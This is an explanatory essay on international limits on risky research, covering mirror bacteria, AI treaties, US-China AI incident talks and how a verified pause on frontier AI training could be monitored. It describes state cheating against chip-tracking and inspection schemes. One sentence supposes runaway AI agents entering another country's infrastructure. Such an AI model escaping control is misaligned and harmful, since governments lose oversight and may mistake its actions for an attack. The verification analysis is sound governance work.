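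The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They recommended that governments and scientists not permit research aimed at making one, and that funders not pay for it. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Later meetings in Paris and Manchester discussed where the limits should lie, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium in 2025.

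No treaty mentions mirror bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium built as a weapon, but not one built out of curiosity. Restraint so far depends on scientists, funders and journals, as it did in the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing. The conditions for restraint are fairly good because few laboratories could attempt the work, nobody has invested much in it, and a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to its maker as to anyone else.

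The difficult part is deciding where to set the limit on mirror-image research. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A team at Westlake University in Hangzhou has made a mirror-image enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make these drugs much cheaper to produce, but building it would also be one of the hardest steps towards a living mirror cell. Chemists who want the drugs therefore have reason to resist an early limit, while people who fear mirror bacteria have reason to set one before the ribosome exists.

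### AI agreements among many countries

The Council of Europe also produced the first treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, and others followed, including Canada and Japan. China did not take part. The United States has not ratified the treaty, which takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council.

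Parties to the treaty must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people harmed by AI systems, assess the systems' risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each country may choose whether to apply the same duties directly to private companies or address them in another way, an option that suited the United States. The treaty leaves out national defence and does not require parties to apply it to national security. It also generally exempts research on systems not yet made available for use, so it barely applies to frontier AI companies while they are building a model. Parties must report to one another within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, and each must have its own oversight body.

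United Nations measures on AI cover more countries, but their terms are weaker. In August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish an annual summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but may not tell governments what to do. The resolution placed the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and the second in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither imposes duties on states, so there is no compliance to verify. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two.

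On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot oblige any government to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers agreed to outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United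 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call goes further than the UN bodies in that companies building frontier models made promises about their own conduct. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, so any promise that slowed them down would have put them at a disadvantage.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks as a result of the May and September meetings together, but the specific commitments date from September.

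On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American export controls on chips. China's Commerce Ministry called a conversation between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place within their regular trade consultations, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News.

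At the summit a few days later, the presidents established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, in which the White House also promised a further exchange "by November 2026". China's Foreign Ministry described the deal in almost the same terms. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

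None of this limits what either country may develop. Trump refused to slow down and also ruled out closer cooperation, saying, "I'm not looking to open it up." It is therefore doubtful that either side would reveal much through the channel. An AI incident can expose a company's most advanced work, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if runaway agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, the first government would have no obvious way to show that it had not ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked what would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, for example) and who would answer at each end. Unless the two governments settle both questions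 beforehand, a hotline would be of little use in the first hours of a crisis.

Some Chinese commentary asked for more than the official texts contain. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, proposed three topics for the November talks between China and the United States. The post, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, said the two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It said they should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a country that fails to report, and should give other countries a voice. People involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been short in September and that both governments planned to take up specific issues in November.

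Bessent's agenda was more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would not restrain either country, but it could matter later because two governments that measure dangerous abilities differently cannot agree on a level at which to stop.

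### Human control and "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account mentioned only the general aims of guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control, without any specific limit on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

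Bessent's wording was also loose. In one sentence he applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then to the much narrower "major military actions". The rule might let a commander approve a whole operation in advance, or it might require approval of every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge in November 2024, that humans and not AI would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Both pledges concern how armed forces use AI, and neither would slow the development of more capable models.

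On 20 November Trump went further than before, saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not describe the guardrails or say when the two countries would negotiate them. Earlier in the trip he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal between the two leaders without an international body, but his statements don't show whether the guardrails would apply to development, to weapons or only to incidents.

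It is less clear what happened to the exchange promised for November. Korea JoongAng Daily took the White House's phrase to refer to the Shenzhen summit, where the presidents discussed AI. But on 24 November, after the summit, a commentary by Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month, and proposed that it turn to what developers must do before they release a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so a separate round either produced nothing they wanted to publish or did not take place on time. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

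The dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so it also depends on relations that have little to do with safety. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The American chip rule of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The meeting still took place, which suggests that the talks can continue despite at least some friction.

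### Why so few agreements limit research

| Agreement | Which of the three take part | Main duty | How others check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological Weapons Convention | China, all EU countries, United States | Make no biological weapons | Voluntary reports in practice; complaints to the Security Council |
| Cartagena Protocol | China, EU | Get consent before exporting seed and similar organisms | National reports; border controls |
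| Oviedo Convention | Some EU countries | Allow no heritable genome editing | National courts; requests for explanation |
| WHO advice of 2021 | All three when issued; United States has since left the WHO | None; recommends review and registration | Voluntary registry |
| Calls against mirror bacteria | No government bound | None; funders and scientists asked to refuse | Peer pressure |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | EU and United States signed | Respect human rights when using AI | Reports to other parties |
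| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all | None | Nothing to check |
| Paris Call | France, but not China or the United States | Test models "where appropriate"; share alerts | None announced |
| Trump–Xi commitments | China, United States | Talk; set up a channel for incidents | None announced |

Rivalry explains much of this, because governments readily accept duties that don't set them back against a competitor. An incident channel helps both countries even if they go on racing, so they need little trust to set one up. But a country that complied with a limit on training while its rival cheated could fall behind. Chip controls, China's main grievance, were kept out of the talks, which left only subjects on which neither side had to give anything up. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead.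 Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress on Chinese AI policy, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Secrecy makes a binding limit even harder to agree on. Inspectors can only confirm that a country is complying if they see things it would rather hide. In 2001 these were biodefence projects and drug companies' processes. In AI they would be training methods, which a rival could copy, and the abilities of unreleased models. The Cartagena Protocol avoids most of this problem because it regulates goods that cross a border, and an importer can test a sack of seed without entering the laboratory that developed it. Limits on research offer other countries no similar point at which to check compliance.

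Treaty drafters also have to choose between strict terms and wide participation. The Oviedo Convention bans heritable editing, and many countries stayed out, some because they found it too strict and others because they found it too lax. The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI treaty wanted the United States to sign, and let governments choose how to treat private companies. The countries that stay out are often those with the most to lose from joining, such as the big crop exporters in the case of the Cartagena Protocol. Limited membership is a bigger problem for AI than for embryo editing. A country that bans edited babies at least keeps the practice out of its own clinics, but nearly all the leading AI developers could carry on as before if a few countries agreed to limit frontier AI without the United States and China.

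Of the agreements covered here, only the Biological Weapons Convention combines a strict ban with nearly universal membership. Its drafters achieved this by leaving out inspections and judging research by its purpose, so a government could join without opening its laboratories to inspectors or closing its defensive programmes.

Modest agreements sometimes lead to stricter ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 1972 they signed their first treaty to cap long-range nuclear missiles. By then each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to rely on the other's word.

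## What a pause that rivals can check would need

Rival states could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle is verification. Each state must show its rival enough to prove that it is complying, but showing too much makes it less safe. If no level of openness proves compliance without endangering either state, both keep arming. The United States gave a similar reason in 2001 for rejecting inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

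An inspector who reads a company's training code to check that it complies with an AI limit can also take its methods back to a rival country. Checks therefore need to establish narrow facts, such as whether a data centre is training a large model, and reveal little else.

### Following the chips

Most proposals start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons, including that computing clusters are easier to watch than data or algorithms, and that frontier training needs enormous amounts of computing power, which have roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by what they need from the other country. A country can use some of them alone, while others require its rival to admit inspectors or accept special hardware.

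Under a typical scheme, each country declares its chips and inspectors count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could start immediately if governments opened their data centres. Inspectors would install cameras to check that no chips left. Future chips could also report their location, and servers around the world would confirm it by timing how fast each chip answered. The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

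Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Developers may become able to train a model across many small sites, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

Inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors could re-run a random sample to see whether the results match. The centre passes if the chip-hours it can't account for are too few for a forbidden training run. A cruder method limits how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still be used to answer customers' questions, but they could not exchange enough data to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology and would not require anyone to see the code.

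Re-running jobs without exposing secrets is harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes devices that tap the data centre's network cables. The inspecting country would receive only hashes, short fingerprints of the data that do not reveal it, while the owner kept the data. Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching data into a sealed computer that gives only an agreed answer, such as whether the job used an approved model. If the owner had altered the data, the hash would not match. This could ease Coe and Vaynman's difficulty, but it relies on guards and inspections to stop the owner from tampering with the taps.

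Whistleblowers and staff interviews can expose a banned project whatever hardware it uses. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. That protection would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
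| Counting chips and filming data centres | Declared chips stay where they are | Possible now with access |
| Satellite images, power use and sales records | Where undeclared data centres may be | Possible now; may miss small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a forbidden project | Possible now |
| Limits on data flow between chips | Chips cannot train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
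| Network taps and re-running samples | Declared jobs match real ones | Pilots |
| Chips that report their location | Chips have not moved | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Secure processors that watch each chip | What the chip is computing | Research; one version might take under two years to design and test |

Two of the pilots are small. The engineering firm Amodo is testing network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a cluster on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, and considers none of the new technology mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, however,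 concludes that countries could verify rules for large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Even good equipment will raise false alarms. A fingerprint might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. If governments accept malfunction as an excuse, cheats will use it, and if they treat every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The working draft therefore recommends agreeing beforehand on how an investigation would proceed and end.

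### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed scenario for such an agreement. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, heavily guarded AI systems work on making stronger ones safe.

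Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips. This is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. The governments would trace existing chips through their makers' sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much power as a city. The chips would then move to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which auditors from the other country could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

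The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that a country would use the other 1.5 percent for a secret military project, and calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The plan must therefore finish its work within that time. The calculation depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's own 98.5 percent estimate. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team admits that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

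China might accept the plan because it is behind, and an agreement that holds both countries to one ceiling would let it catch up. The United States would give up its lead, but it could slow down without fearing that China would overtake it.

Better algorithms could defeat any plan that relies on counting chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by steering companies towards gains that come from adding chips, which auditors can count. It also requires companies to publish their research. One commenter on *AI 2040* instead wanted a ban on sharing new methods. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each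 could use it without the other finding out.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan examines what happens if a country keeps all its chips during a pause and then attempts a breakout, a secret advance meant to win a lead before the other parties to the agreement can respond. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, and both countries stop making their models stronger for 36 months while continuing safety research and adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but a later breakout would have more computing power. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it broke out at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months if it broke out after two years.

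The agreement has to be worth more to each country than cheating. Gan gives each of them 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If monitors catch the breakout in time, the rival restarts and both get 1. Let q be the probability of catching it in time. Cheating is then worth

3.2(1 − q) + q = 3.2 − 2.2q

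on average, which is no more than the 2.5 for complying once q reaches about 32 percent.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In the model, monitors would discover a breakout after a random delay, which is shorter on average for better monitors. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and at Gan's prices this buys monitors that take 18 months on average to discover a breakout. Such monitors need at least 6.9 months to have a 32 percent chance of catching one. As chips accumulate, a breakout takes less than 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the pause is worth.

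| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to discovery that deters cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 (a race is worth 1) |

Month 18.9 is the last date on which both countries would choose to pay for the agreement. By then, catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. If they also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the date moves to month 25.5 because the pause is more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, when so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the date falls to month 10.9. If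 monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement.

These dates depend on several assumptions:

- The payoffs are invented. Gan has no evidence of how much governments value survival or control of AI.
- Monitoring costs only money. Coe and Vaynman's main obstacle, the secrets that inspections give away, is not in the model.
- Monitors never raise false alarms.
- Being overtaken during the pause counts as a strategic defeat. In the same simulation, a leader that is overtaken but restarts on schedule still builds AI that beats top experts first.
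- A breakout by the leader always takes 12 months to become decisive. If growing computing power shortens that time too, the date falls to month 12.4.
- Governments put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent. At the 80 percent in Gan's simulations, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race a cheat, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. The agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

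Deterrence also offers less protection here than it seems to, because a country that cheated despite a 32 percent chance of discovery would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what the countries would be willing to pay for.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The main example assumes that the follower does very little research of its own. If the follower's computing power is closer to China's, it catches up in 9.1 months and the agreement lasts only until month 8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the two countries could start an agreement only if monitoring became much cheaper.

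If the two countries are also equally capable, one that cheats takes the lead on the first day, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not enough to win. If a breakout is decisive after six months' worth of full-speed progress, the countries never reach an agreement. If it needs 12 months' worth, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

Plan A would deliberately make the rivals equal and then pause for five years, past all of these dates. It can still be consistent with Gan's model, because it limits how many chips a cheating country can use. In the model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the chips would start at about 12 percent of full speed. If it could not add more chips, it would take almost 12 years to make the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first 12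 months. That is close to the AI Futures Project's own estimate. A country could also expel the auditors and use all its chips, but its rival would know at once. For a long pause, finding nearly all the chips and controlling new ones therefore matters more than catching a breakout quickly.

### Why biology is harder to check

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask when rivals can control a technology that has both civilian and military uses. They argue that it depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more about the inspected country when the technology is widespread.

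A pause in biology would be hard for rivals to check, because a team testing a vaccine may grow the same virus with the same equipment as a team building a weapon. A bank and an army can also use the same AI model, but a cap on training could apply to every model whatever its purpose. A government could hardly cap all work on viruses without stopping medical research.

Biology also has no equivalent of the advanced chip. A frontier training run may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a dangerous experiment fits in a few rooms. Many companies in many countries sell incubators, DNA sequencers and fermenters to hospitals, universities and breweries. A pathogen multiplies, so a country could destroy all but one vial of its stock and grow the rest back. Even the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden. When a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax in 1979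 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

Checks on biology would have to cover the few points where outsiders can see the work, and DNA orders are probably the best of these. Anyone who wants to build a modified virus without starting from a sample usually has to buy pieces of DNA, and a small number of large companies supply much of the market. IFP wants Congress to require American sellers to screen both customers and orders. But buyers can split an order among several companies, some can now make DNA on machines in their own laboratories, and someone who already has a natural pathogen may need to order very little.

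High-containment laboratories are easier to find. Only a few dozen work at the highest level, and governments know where they are because each needs special air handling and official permission. Inspectors could visit them and compare their records with their staff and equipment. Inspecting only these laboratories would miss a good deal of risky research, because the disputed bird flu experiments in Rotterdam and Wisconsin took place in laboratories one level lower, which are much more common.

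Publications show who is working on what, and a sudden halt in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. But monitoring publications during a pause would detect only people who want credit for their work, and even they would have a reason to stay quiet if publishing could bring a penalty.

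Weak checks may be enough for some biological research. In Gan's calculation, the monitoring needed depends on how much a country gains by cheating. Lowering the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.6 reduces the chance of discovery needed to deter it from 32 percent to 6 percent. A laboratory gains little by being the only one to make a virus more transmissible, so a pause on that research might hold with DNA screening and occasional visits. A government that wants a weapon gains much more from secrecy, and such checks would probably not stop it.

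### Keeping the option open

Governments could prepare for an AI pause without agreeing to one. IFP recommends that the US government work with industry to develop verification tools and build a data centre that outsiders could fully check. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. This work requires expensive equipment, as one rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million. Intelligence agencies could map foreign data centres, and the Commerce Department could keep a register of chip sales. American and Chinese officials could use their new AI dialogue to discuss which tools they would accept and who would audit.

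Governments have started research on verification before agreeing to a treaty. The US Defense Department began Project Vela, its research on detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for verifying another treaty, and their governments then strengthened that treaty's verification rules.

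Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places, and researchers keep publishing ways to train models across many small sites. The hardest change to reverse would be the creation of a dangerous model. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, so inspectors would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

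Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply at any date, so it can't show how urgent action is now. It is a stronger argument for steps that sacrifice little than for steps that sacrifice a lot. Barnett proposes, for example, putting location reporting in new chips and selling small buyers remote access instead of chips. Keeping chip factories in few countries would also make chips easier to track, but this would require export controls, which China resents. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have also drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) say they believe this treaty would work if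 countries adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

Political will can change faster than technology. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's book, domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control between adversaries possible. Most of the tools that protect secrets still need years of work, so if such an opportunity came soon, negotiators would have to rely on counting chips, visiting data centres and listening to whistleblowers, or ask both countries to switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it.
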